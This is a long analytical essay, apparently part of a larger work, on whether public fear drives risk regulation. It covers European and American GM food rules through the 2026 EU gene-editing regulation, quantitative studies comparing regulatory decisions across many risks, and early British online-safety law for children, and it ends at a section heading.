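The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first proposed rules for GM organisms in 1988, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026). Denmark and Germany were writing strict national laws, and the Commission wanted one set of rules for the single market. Campaigners in both countries had pressed for restrictions, but no GM food was on sale, and most Europeans had little reason to think about it.

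In 1992 the European consumers' organisation told the Commission that a faster procedure could follow for some products once regulators had gained experience. The request was precautionary but showed little sign of panic. The basic European rule, which requires premarket approval for crops because they are genetically modified, fails the timing test for the strong claim.

### From mad cow disease to the halt in approvals

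On 20 March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease. Two weeks later the EU approved imports of GM soya, and the first shipments arrived that autumn. American exporters had mixed it with ordinary soya, an ingredient of many processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. The two risks were unrelated, but European officials had vouched for the safety of both products.

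In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize, although most member governments opposed it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks. That April about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops.

British shoppers were calmer at first. From early 1996, two supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled, cheaper purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. Then in August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that rats fed experimental GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. His institute suspended him. The story became a national scandal in February 1999, when a group of scientists publicly defended him. In June the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the data and judged the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion.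 No company had sold the potatoes, but by summer the main British supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products or promised to.

Companies received their last approvals under the 1990 directive in October 1998. On 24 June 1999, at a meeting of environment ministers, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Approvals resumed on 19 May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn for food. The halt lasted just under five years from the declaration, or about five and a half from the last approvals.

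No law created the halt. An approval needed 62 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national ministers vote, so governments with 26 votes could block one. The five had 30, although only about 35 per cent of the EU's people lived in their countries:

10 (France) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Greece) + 3 (Denmark) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30

When ministers deadlocked, the Commission could approve a product itself, as it had with the maize in 1997, but this time it did not. The European Parliament had threatened in 1997 to dismiss the Commission over its handling of BSE, and in March 1999 the whole Commission resigned over an unrelated scandal. Its officials had good reason to fear blame for forcing another unpopular food on Europe.

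The halt is good evidence that public alarm can stop a technology, but the alarm took effect through an approval system that was almost a decade old. Under that system, the five governments could block GM crops with a minority of votes. If Europe had allowed the crops by default, the governments would have needed a majority to restrict them.

### European opinion and the rules of 2001 and 2003

Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey programme, periodically asked people whether biotechnology would improve their lives. The figures for 1991, 1999 and 2005 come from CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*, the 2002 figure from Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech*, and the 2010 figure from Nanowerk.

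| Survey | Optimistic about biotechnology | State of EU law |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | About the same as in 2005 | Directive adopted the year before |
| 1999 | 41% | Approvals halted |
| 2002 | 44% of those with an opinion | Stricter directive taking effect |
| 2005 | 52% | Labelling rules in force, approvals resumed |
| 2010 | 53% | First approval for growing a GM crop since 1998 |

The EU thus wrote its strictest rules while optimism was recovering. The Commission had proposed the 2001 directive in February 1998, after BSE but six months before Pusztai's broadcast. The directive limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after release. Two 2003 regulations gave the scientific assessment to a new European Food Safety Authority and required labels on food if more than 0.9 per cent of any ingredient was GM.

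However, the question about optimism covered medicine as well as food, and GM food stayed unpopular. SeedQuest (2006) reported that confidence in EU regulation had risen by 2005, but found no evidence that people had become more willing to buy GM food. In the 2010 survey, 61 per cent of Europeans opposed encouraging GM food and 23 per cent supported it. Only 5 per cent strongly supported it, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *Eurobarometer*. Opinion did not recover on this measure, and the rules of 2001 and 2003 look much more like a response to public opinion.

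Europe's rules only partly match the public's fear of GM food. Oil from GM soya must be labelled even when it contains no trace of altered DNA, so the requirement responds more to a demand for choice than to any danger in the food. But meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label. Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soya products a year, most of them GM, and its livestock farmers depend on them. Requiring labels on these animal products would have been expensive for farmers and very awkward for politicians.

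The rules also favoured large companies. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti write in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026) that developing a product under these rules often costs several tens of millions of euros, which in effect limits the market to multinationals.

### The WTO case and the crops nobody grows

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had halted approvals from June 1999 until at least August 2003 and had unduly delayed its decisions. It also found that national bans in six countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM foods were safe or whether Europe's approval system was lawful in itself.

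Approvals had already resumed by then, and the ruling changed little. European governments still deadlocked over new GM foods, but the Commission now used its power to approve them for import. However, European farmers grow almost no GM crops except MON 810, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

A 2015 law made national bans easier to defend. A government can now seek to exclude a GM crop from its territory without giving a specific justification (Blenkinsop, 2026). Seventeen countries and regions of two others used the procedure in 2015. An Italian farmer who planted MON 810 anyway was fined €50,000 and ordered to destroy the plants. In February 2026 the EU's top court upheld Italy's ban, noting that the company holding the approval had tacitly agreed to it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically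 modified*, 2026).

This arrangement suits politicians because a government facing hostile voters can ban a crop without showing that it is dangerous, while feed imports continue as before.

### StarLink and the American response

The United States had its own GM food scare over StarLink, an insect-resistant maize that the EPA approved in 1998 only for animal feed and industrial uses. Its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion, as many allergens do, and the EPA could not rule out allergic reactions in people. In September 2000 campaigners announced they had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled some 300 products, even though farmers had planted StarLink on less than one per cent of the country's maize land.

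Some people reported allergic reactions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood samples and found no evidence of an allergy to the protein.

StarLink had most of the features of a focusing event. It was sudden, easy to understand and traceable to one company, Aventis, which gave up its licence and paid large settlements. The EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone. In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a new GM food, but it never finished the rule, and Congress passed no law. The scare put GM food on the agenda, as the weak claim would predict, but American regulation changed little.

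That autumn, a federal court also upheld the FDA's 1992 policy, which critics of GM food had challenged in a lawsuit. The judge ruled that consumer demand alone did not entitle the agency to require labels. People who wanted labels now needed Congress or the states to require them.

Supporters of compulsory labels nearly won in several states. California voters rejected the labels in 2012 by about 51 to 49 per cent, after food and seed companies had outspent the supporters several times over. Oregon voters rejected them in 2014 by fewer than 1,000 votes. But Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law that year, to take effect on 1 July 2016, which meant companies might need different labels in different states.

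That same July, Congress passed the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Law, which requires companies to disclose GM ingredients nationwide but overrode Vermont's law and banned states from writing their own. Companies may use the word "bioengineered", which few shoppers knew, or a code that customers scan with a phone. Unlike Europe's rules, the Department of Agriculture's rules exempted refined ingredients such as sugar and oil if tests could not detect altered DNA.

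The law gave the public a version of the labels it wanted, about 15 years after polls first showed overwhelming support for them. It passed when it did mainly because of Vermont's deadline, and companies that wanted a single, unobtrusive national standard shaped much of its content. This is client politics, though public opinion had forced the companies to accept some kind of label.

### Whether Americans were less afraid

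Poll results on whether Americans think GM foods are safe vary greatly with the question and the year. In a Gallup poll in September 1999, 27 per cent of Americans thought GM foods were a serious health hazard and 53 per cent did not. In June 2001, after StarLink, an ABC News poll found that 52 per cent thought GM foods were unsafe, 35 per cent thought they were safe, and 93 per cent wanted compulsory labels. In 2014, the Pew Research Center found that 57 per cent considered GM foods generally unsafe.

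Americans were probably less worried about GM crops than Europeans in the late 1990s, when the rules diverged most sharply. No survey asked both groups the same questions throughout the period, so the gap can't be measured exactly. Americans also trusted their regulators more. In a 1997 survey, more than four in five trusted what the FDA and the Department of Agriculture said about biotechnology. By 2001 about half of Americans doubted that GM food was safe, but hardly any new restrictions followed.

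American worry may also have been shallow. In a 2006 survey for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only about a quarter of Americans thought they had ever eaten GM food, though nearly all must have. Someone who tells a pollster that GM food is unsafe may not care enough to change brands, let alone vote on the issue. These polls did not measure dread in the psychologists' sense, which would be harder to ignore.

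American officials sometimes deferred to public fear. In the 1980s Monsanto wanted to test a soil bacterium engineered to kill a maize pest. The EPA's scientific advisers considered the risk negligible, but according to Miller the agency refused permission on the grounds that public opinion wasn't ready. Monsanto then closed its research programme on such microbes. Miller, who wrote the FDA's opinion on the trial, is partisan, but his account suggests that American regulators were not simply bolder than European ones.

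### Trust, shops, farms and votes

Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2010), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, trace Europe's 1990s crisis of confidence in technology and regulation to BSE, contaminated blood and similar failures. That loss of confidence explains why official reassurance about GM soya worked so badly. France, for instance, which went through scandals over both blood and beef, supported the insect-resistant maize in 1996 but joined the blocking group in 1999.

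But BSE cannot be the whole explanation. Optimism about biotechnology had been falling since 1991, five years before the announcement about BSE. *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) found the same steady decline in Britain, the country with by far the most BSE. Austria's government and voters were among the most hostile to GM crops, but the country did not find its first infected cow until 2001. The British government, which bore the most responsibility for BSE, stayed broadly in favour of GM crops and was not one of the five that blocked approvals.

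Retailers probably did as much as governments to keep GM food off European shelves. A supermarket that dropped GM ingredients lost little, because shoppers saw no benefit in them, and one that kept them risked a rival advertising itself as GM-free. Once GM labels became compulsory, they worked as warnings, and few brands wanted to print them. American companies could also reject GM ingredients without being forced to. In 2000 McDonald's asked its suppliers to stop using a GM potato that resisted beetles, although no agency had restricted it, and Monsanto withdrew from the potato business the next year. But GM maize and soya went into hundreds of products, and without labels American shoppers could not tell which ones to avoid.

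American and European farmers had opposing interests in GM crops. By 1999 American farmers were growing GM soya on about half their soya land, so they had a stake in keeping it legal and exporting it. European farmers grew little soya, and the halt kept out some of their American competitors' maize. But protecting European farmers doesn't fully account for the halt. European companies, including some of the world's largest seed and chemical firms, lost a great deal from it, and Europe went on importing GM soya, the crop that mattered most to American exporters.

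Institutions account for more of the difference between European and American regulation than any of these factors. European opponents needed only a minority of ministers to block a crop, while American opponents needed a majority in Congress to change the rules. The same amount of worry would therefore have had more effect in Europe. Fear still mattered there, because ministers would have had little reason to vote against GM crops if the public had been indifferent.

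Wiener points out in *Whose Precaution After All?* (2003) that the United States was more cautious than Europe about mad cow disease in donated blood. Europe's caution about GM food therefore doesn't show that Europeans are more timid in general.

### Gene editing and the EU law of 2026

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's top court ruled that plants made with these methods fall under the GM rules. Breeders could still use radiation to cause thousands of random mutations and sell the resulting plants without GM approval, but they needed approval to sell a plant in which they had made one of the same mutations deliberately with CRISPR.

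Getting that approval was close to impossible. Companies had to supply a test that could identify their plant, but a laboratory often cannot tell a small edit from a natural mutation, according to Verfassungsblog. Regnault-Roger and her colleagues report that 92 per cent of recorded edits are small changes that switch off a gene. Several countries had meanwhile relaxed their rules for such plants, including Japan, where a company was selling an edited tomato.

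The Council asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and the Commission proposed a law in July 2023. Regulation 2026/1388 divides the plants into two groups.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Those with larger or more complex changes |
| Risk assessment | None, once officials have verified the category | Required, as for other GM plants |
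| Labels | Seeds only | Seeds and food |
| National bans on growing | Not allowed | Allowed |

In a category 1 plant, for example, breeders may insert or replace stretches of DNA up to 20 letters long at no more than three places in a gene that codes for a protein. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that Parliament asked for one exception: plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides cannot be in category 1, however small the change. The first GM crops had these traits, so the old controversy still affects what the law covers.

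EU governments narrowly approved the text in April 2026, with six voting against and three abstaining (Council of the European Union, 2026). The 18 in favour represented 66.59 per cent of the EU's population, the campaign site Inf'OGM reported, and the minimum was 65. Sweden has a little over two per cent of the population, so the law would have failed without its vote.

A decline in public fear probably made the change possible. In 2010, 66 per cent of Europeans told Eurobarometer that they were worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, 27 per cent named GM ingredients among their main concerns about food. The second survey limited people to five concerns, so part of the fall comes from the change in question. Verfassungsblog notes that Europeans almost never find authorised GM products in their food, which may have let them forget the subject.

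Declining fear alone probably doesn't explain why the EU relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants, since it left the rules for older GM crops almost unchanged. The arguments for gene-edited plants were also stronger, and their supporters were better organised. Regulators had decades of experience with GM crops and had found no new hazards. The Commission presented edited plants as a way to use fewer pesticides and cope with drought, which gave environmentally minded politicians a reason to support them. Others worried that Europe would fall behind its competitors.

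Farmers, breeders, processors and traders wanted the law too. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition Urges Swift EU Adoption of New Genomic Technique Regulations* (2026) reports that 31 of their organisations urged the EU to pass it without compulsory labels. In 2024, 376 companies, including the supermarket groups REWE and Spar Austria, had signed a letter calling for labels, according to TVC News. The retailers lost this time, and AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) calls the result a model that the large seed companies had long pursued.

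Patents caused the longest dispute. Parliament at first wanted to ban them on gene-edited plants because small breeders feared that large companies would control the useful traits. In late 2025, under Denmark's presidency of the Council, governments accepted patents in return for promises that the Commission would monitor the market and help small firms obtain licences. The deal settled a conflict between businesses and had little to do with whether the plants were safe to eat.

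In 2024, researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury, whose members studied gene-edited plants and recommended naming them in ingredient lists and banning patents on them. The law does not require such labelling for category 1 plants, and it allows patents on them. One small jury cannot represent European opinion, but its demands were about choice and ownership, and fear of illness does not seem to have been its main concern.

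The governments that voted against the law mostly raised the same issues. In statements collected in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on plants* (2026), Austria, Slovakia and others objected to the missing labels, and Croatia asked the EU to take account of public opinion. Several also wanted a risk assessment for every edited plant.

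Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then the GM rules cover edited plants, according to the European Commission. By that date, the Commission must write the detailed procedures for verifying category 1 plants.

According to TASR's *PM Fico*, Prime Minister Robert Fico announced on 2 September that Slovakia would challenge the law in court, saying "we don't know what it could do to people". GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that by 23 September the EU's courts had registered Slovakia's case and another from a group led by German organic plant breeders.

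## Studies that compare many risks at once, since 1987

Fear seems to be a powerful cause of regulation if we look at Germany's reactor closures and Europe's halt on GM crops, but a weak one if we look at the failed recombinant DNA bills. Studies of dozens or hundreds of risks depend less on which cases a writer picks, but most of them measure harm and regulation much better than they measure fear.

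### The EPA's comparison of 1987

In 1986 Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, started the project that found the agency's priorities were closer to the public's than to its own experts'. He asked about 75 of the agency's managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. They judged each problem separately for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials, and did not combine the results into one score. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the group, compared their rankings with Roper polls from 1984 to 1986.

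| Problem | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA staff's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High to medium |
| Pesticides on food | 7 | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Genetic engineering | 12 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Global warming | 15 | High for ecology and welfare |

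Hazardous waste was the clearest example of the disagreement. In the Roper polls, 76 per cent of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 per cent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Allen pointed out that waste sites are an involuntary risk with an identifiable culprit and no obvious benefit to the neighbours. Household chemicals and stale indoor air are familiar, and nobody in particular is to blame for them.

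The comparison is seriously flawed as a test of what drives regulation, because Thomas had asked the staff to rank the risks that remained under existing controls. If the EPA had spent heavily on a dangerous problem and brought it under control, the staff would have ranked it low, and the spending would have looked like a response to public worry. Allen also called his analysis of the polls rough and gave no numerical measure of the agency's priorities.

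The cause of the match between the agency's priorities and public opinion is also unclear. The polls came several years after the Superfund law, and publicity about the clean-ups may have kept people worried. Thomas said the EPA's budget had to cover its legal duties first. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) lists detailed statutes, public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data as obstacles to setting priorities objectively.

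### What it costs to save a year of life

Other researchers looked for signs of fear in what different rules cost. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

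Tengs and her colleagues did not measure fear, though their results are roughly what one would expect if governments spent the most on the hazards people dread. Many of the 587 measures were also never in force. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002), a law professor at Georgetown University, traced the measures back to the original studies. Nine of the ten most expensive were toxin controls, and no agency had adopted any of the nine. The most expensive, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, had never been proposed as a rule.

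In a 1996 follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the earlier research, claimed that the country could save another 60,200 lives a year by moving money to cheaper measures. Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder". Heinzerling found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in this study had never taken effect, so there was often no spending on them to redirect.

Agencies had often rejected the toxin controls because they cost too much. This counts against the strong claim, since officials who followed only public fear would have adopted more of them. However, the 1996 list also included 21 bans on asbestos products that the EPA issued and a court later overturned.

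Heinzerling also objected to how the researchers counted benefits. They left out illnesses that do not kill and damage to wildlife, and they discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year. Suppose a rule prevents a death from cancer 30 years from now. Its value today is

1 ÷ 1.05³⁰ ≈ 0.23

or less than a quarter of a life, so the rule appears more than four times as expensive as one that prevents a death this year. A 30-year delay alone could not produce the 58-fold gap between the medians for toxins and injuries, but Heinzerling had found larger effects in other work. Some measures also appeared twice with very different costs. Controlling arsenic from glass factories cost $2.3 million per year of life in one entry and $51 million in another.

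Tengs defended both studies in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Tengs relied on experts who thought some companies had adopted the controls voluntarily, and noted that safety and medical measures had uncounted benefits too. The point about uncounted benefits is fair. But it is hard to believe that companies voluntarily adopted controls that cost millions of dollars per life, and Tengs did not say which controls the experts meant.

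### Pesticide bans

A list of costs cannot show why an agency adopted one rule and rejected another. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) examined both kinds of decision for 19 pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA decided whether farmers could continue to use each pesticide on each food crop. Between 1975 and 1989 it made 245 such decisions and banned 96 uses.

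Their model was a probit regression, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(ban) = P(aR + bB + cX + u ≥ 0)

R stands for the risks of the pesticide, B for its benefits to farmers, X for the groups that sent comments to the EPA, and u for influences that could not be measured. The researchers estimated the weights a, b and c from the decisions. If the EPA weighed risks against benefits, as the law required, a should be positive and b negative. If lobbying also mattered, c should not be zero.

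| Average where data existed | Banned uses | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cancer risk to people applying the pesticide | 1.2 in 100 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Farmers' losses in the first year after a ban | $2.9 million | $15.7 million |
| Environmental groups commented | 73% | 33% |
| Growers' organisations commented | 4% | 14% |

An extra $1 million in benefits to farmers lowered the chance of a ban by about one percentage point. Comments from environmental groups made a ban much more likely, and comments from growers made it less likely.

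The EPA's decisions implied that it would accept costs of about $35 million to prevent one case of cancer among workers who applied pesticides, but only $60,000 to prevent one among people who ate the food. Public fear explains this gap poorly. Shoppers cannot see pesticide residues or easily avoid them, so dread should have led the EPA to accept higher costs to protect shoppers than workers. In the Roper polls, the public ranked pollutants at work and pesticides on food sixth and seventh.

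Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials cared more about workers because each worker faced a much larger risk and was easier to identify. Officials also knew that the estimates for food were exaggerated, because they were calculated as if every crop carried the maximum legal residue. The $60,000 figure is uncertain, because risks to consumers had a statistically clear effect in only one version of the model.

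The regression can separate the effects of measured risk, economic benefits and organised pressure, but not the effect of public opinion, which Cropper and colleagues did not measure. The estimated effect of environmental groups may include some effect of public alarm, because the groups could have commented most on pesticides that were already in the news. Fear may also have influenced which pesticides the EPA reviewed. The study is therefore better evidence against the strong claim than against the weak one.

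Much of the sample also concerns one fungicide, captan, which accounted for 65 of the 245 decisions and 44 of the 96 bans. Almost half the uses had no estimate of the risk to people applying the pesticide. A later thesis supervised by Cropper, *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, covered 2,722 uses and found that risks to consumers influenced the EPA's steps to reduce people's exposure.

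### Hazardous waste clean-ups

Studies of Superfund provide better evidence that politics and mistaken perceptions affect rules. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) examined decisions at 130 hazardous waste sites and found that political factors and biased perceptions of risk largely determined how much risk regulators were willing to leave at a site.

The regulators themselves showed biases consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, the habit of staying too close to an initial figure. They gave risks to hypothetical future residents as much weight as risks to current residents.

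Viscusi and Hamilton also used quantile regression, which can estimate a factor's effect on the most expensive clean-ups separately from its effect on typical ones. Political factors influenced the cost per case of cancer prevented, most strongly at the least efficient sites. A press account, *Hazardous decisions*, quotes their conclusion that most of the significant influences "do not follow the expected pattern for efficient risk management".

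*How costly is "clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999), a related study of 150 sites, found that most clean-ups would each prevent less than a tenth of a case of cancer, at a cost of over $100 million per case prevented. A critic in *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that cancer was often not the main danger. At mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean, the main concern is often that lead will damage people's nervous systems.

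The law is another explanation for the high costs. Hamilton and Viscusi acknowledge that in 1986 Congress told the EPA to prefer permanent clean-ups and meet strict standards. An official who followed those instructions would have approved expensive projects even without being afraid. But the law applied to every site, so it cannot easily explain why political factors led to differences between sites.

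Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper reached a more favourable view of the EPA after studying clean-up decisions at over 100 sites. The agency preferred burning contaminated soil to sealing it in place, but it also took cost into account. At larger sites it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million extra to burn the soil. They found little evidence that the social and economic make-up of the surrounding community affected this choice. Their study does not directly contradict the other one, which is mainly about how much risk to leave rather than which clean-up method to use. A community's income is also a poor guide to its political influence.

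Even Viscusi and Hamilton's results only partly support the strong claim. Local politics may influence the EPA because residents are afraid, but it may equally do so because politicians want to bring federal money home. And if officials misjudge risks in the same way as the public, they may write rules out of fear even when the public is calm.

### Nine British regimes

Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's research in Britain is the most direct attempt to test public opinion against other explanations of regulation. Their hypothesis of minimal state protection predicts that the government will do more about hazards that people cannot easily deal with themselves. It would do little about radon beyond giving advice, because homeowners can buy a test and improve the ventilation. It would do more about benzene in the air, since pedestrians can't test for it or avoid breathing it.

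In their paper on four regimes, Hood and colleagues compared these predictions with how the British government gathered information, set standards and changed people's behaviour. Separating these activities is useful because a government can adopt a strict standard to calm the public and then barely enforce it. Only the regime for dangerous dogs roughly matched the hypothesis. In the other three, the state sometimes did more than the hypothesis implied and sometimes less.

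Public opinion and organised interests both helped to explain the misfits, and they sometimes pulled in opposite directions. Opinion seems to have influenced the rules as well as the agenda, which goes further than the weak claim. But the strong claim does not account for lobbies that can push a regime away from what the public wants.

Their 2001 book, *The Government of Risk*, extended the research to nine regimes, including those for local road safety and the risk that convicted paedophiles would reoffend. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, they compared each regime's context with its content. Context meant the type of risk, public attitudes and organised interests. Content meant how much regulation there was, how the government organised it, and the attitudes and working habits of the people who ran it.

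The book covered three hazards in two settings each: radon in homes and workplaces, benzene in the open air and at work, and pesticide residues in food and drinking water. Because the substance is the same in both settings, its chemistry cannot explain why the government would treat it differently, though people's exposure and the cost of reducing it may still differ.

The study found substantial differences among the nine regimes. It concluded that sweeping theories, such as the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society" preoccupied with the dangers it creates, did not fully explain the growth of risk regulation or how countries regulate. A general rise in anxiety would not easily explain why one country handles its risks so unevenly.

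Nine regimes from one country are too few for precise estimates, and they were not chosen at random. The four-case paper also treated public and media opinion as a single influence, although newspaper coverage can be more heated than readers' opinions. As with officials' fear of blame, an explanation based on two opposing forces is hard to refute unless researchers measure both forces in advance.

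### A random sample from the United States and Europe

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than Europe's until about 1990, and that Europe's were generally stricter after that. He attributed the reversal to changes in public opinion, in political leaders' preferences and in the criteria governments used to judge policies.

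In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested the reversal on a random sample of risks. They listed almost 3,000 environmental, health and safety risks from the literature, drew 100, and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. Wiener (2014) gives the results in the slides *Risk Policy*.

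| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |

The remaining 12 followed other patterns. The 21 shifts towards Europe outnumber the 14 towards the United States, but 35 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about three times in ten. Only five risks showed a complete reversal from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

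Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, accused Vogel of generalising from prominent examples. They mostly agreed with him about the individual cases, including that Europe had become stricter on GM food, beef hormones, chemicals and climate change. They disagreed with him about mad cow disease, counting the American limits on blood donors as evidence of greater American caution. Vogel left those limits out because he did not think business caused the risk.

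By their account, Vogel replied that he had meant only important health and safety risks caused by business. They found that at least 80 of their 100 risks had business causes. These included all five reversals, so the share of reversals rose from 5 to about 6 per cent.

Vogel also thought that giving more weight to important risks would show a larger shift towards Europe. Wiener and colleagues answered that tobacco and fine particles in the air probably do the most harm, and that the United States had become stricter on both. This is a strong reply if importance means deaths, but Vogel's definition also included cost and political prominence. A sample that counts every risk equally is a poor guide to the few that dominate politics.

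Most people have probably never heard of most of the risks on a list of 2,878, so public dread can hardly explain how governments regulate them. The random sample is therefore good evidence against the strong claim as a general theory, but fear may still determine the rules for the few risks that frighten millions of people. Vogel's cases are more relevant to those risks, but he had no way to tell how typical they were when he chose them.

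Wiener and his co-authors also changed their wording. In 2005 they reported "some evidence of a modest shift" towards European precaution since about 1990, while in 2013 they stressed that there was no significant trend. Both descriptions fit a small change in a sample of 100. The scores cover only official standards, so a strict rule would count as strict even if nobody enforced it.

Their explanation gives fear a larger role than their criticism of Vogel might suggest. Wiener thinks crises and the availability heuristic explain the uneven pattern better than any general difference between Americans and Europeans. He admits that some crises had effects far away, as when Germany closed reactors after an accident in Japan. But he and his colleagues could not study the politics behind all 100 risks, so this explanation rests mainly on their separate case studies.

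### Whether nations fear different things

If Americans and Europeans fear different hazards, their fears might still explain why each is stricter about some of them. Weber and Ancker reviewed the evidence in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* (2010). Researchers in many countries have found that people judge hazards on the same two dimensions, dread and the unknown, but place particular hazards differently from country to country. Hungarians were more concerned than Americans about everyday dangers such as driving. Unlike American students, Japanese students saw nuclear hazards as old and familiar.

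Some of the clearest evidence on willingness to take risks comes from a study of financial investments in four countries. Chinese participants thought the risks were smallest and offered to pay the most, while Americans thought they were largest and offered the least. Germans were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans. After the researchers adjusted for perceived risk, nationality no longer affected how much people would pay.

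This does not fit the stereotype of bold Americans and timid Europeans. It also suggests that nations that behave differently may disagree about how large a risk is rather than how much risk to accept. But attitudes to financial risk may not carry over to food or nuclear reactors. In another experiment, Chinese participants took more risks than Americans with investments, but not with academic work or medicine. The researchers' explanation was that relatives and friends can help someone who loses money but cannot replace lost health.

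Trust in institutions may matter too. A study in Sweden, Spain, France and the United Kingdom found that people who trusted institutions less saw greater risks, but the relationship was fairly weak.

Weber and Ancker concluded that governments may be responding partly to public perceptions, but left open whether this explains the differences between American and European rules. To find out, researchers would need to ask Americans and Europeans the same questions about the same hazards, preferably before governments regulated them. Hammitt and colleagues scored how strictly governments regulated 100 risks but did not measure how much people dreaded them, while the psychologists measured fear of hazards they had chosen themselves.

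## Children and social media, 2017 to 2026

Until the late 2010s, social media companies faced few rules written for children. Most platforms set their minimum age at 13 because of a 1998 US children's privacy law, and younger children could join by entering a false date of birth. By July 2026, 20 countries had proposed or introduced limits on children's use, and five had limits in force, according to AFP's *Countries move to ban social media for children* (2026).

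### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017. In January 2019 her father told the BBC he believed Instagram had helped kill her, and the story became national news. Within weeks Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm. In April the British government published a white paper proposing a legal duty of care for online companies, with a regulator to enforce it.

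Ministers had started work on a law before most people had heard of Molly. They published a green paper on internet safety the month before she died, and promised legislation in May 2018. That year Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, adapted the duty of care from health and safety law. The publicity in 2019 therefore added pressure for a law that ministers were already planning, as the weak claim would predict. Even then, Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until autumn 2023, after three changes of prime minister.

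The inquest into Molly Russell's death took place while the Online Safety Bill was before Parliament. Molly had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram in her last six months, and 2,100 of them concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. In September 2022 the coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This was an official finding of harm, though one case cannot show how common the harm is.

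The Act's rules on children closely match the fears her death had raised. Platforms must keep children from seeing pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Coroners investigating a child's death can obtain data from platforms through Ofcom, a power that bereaved parents had campaigned for. Other parts of the Act had different origins. Banks and consumer groups won rules against fraudulent advertising, and the government dropped its plan to regulate "legal but harmful" material seen by adults after Conservative MPs objected that it threatened free speech.

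### The Facebook documents of 2021

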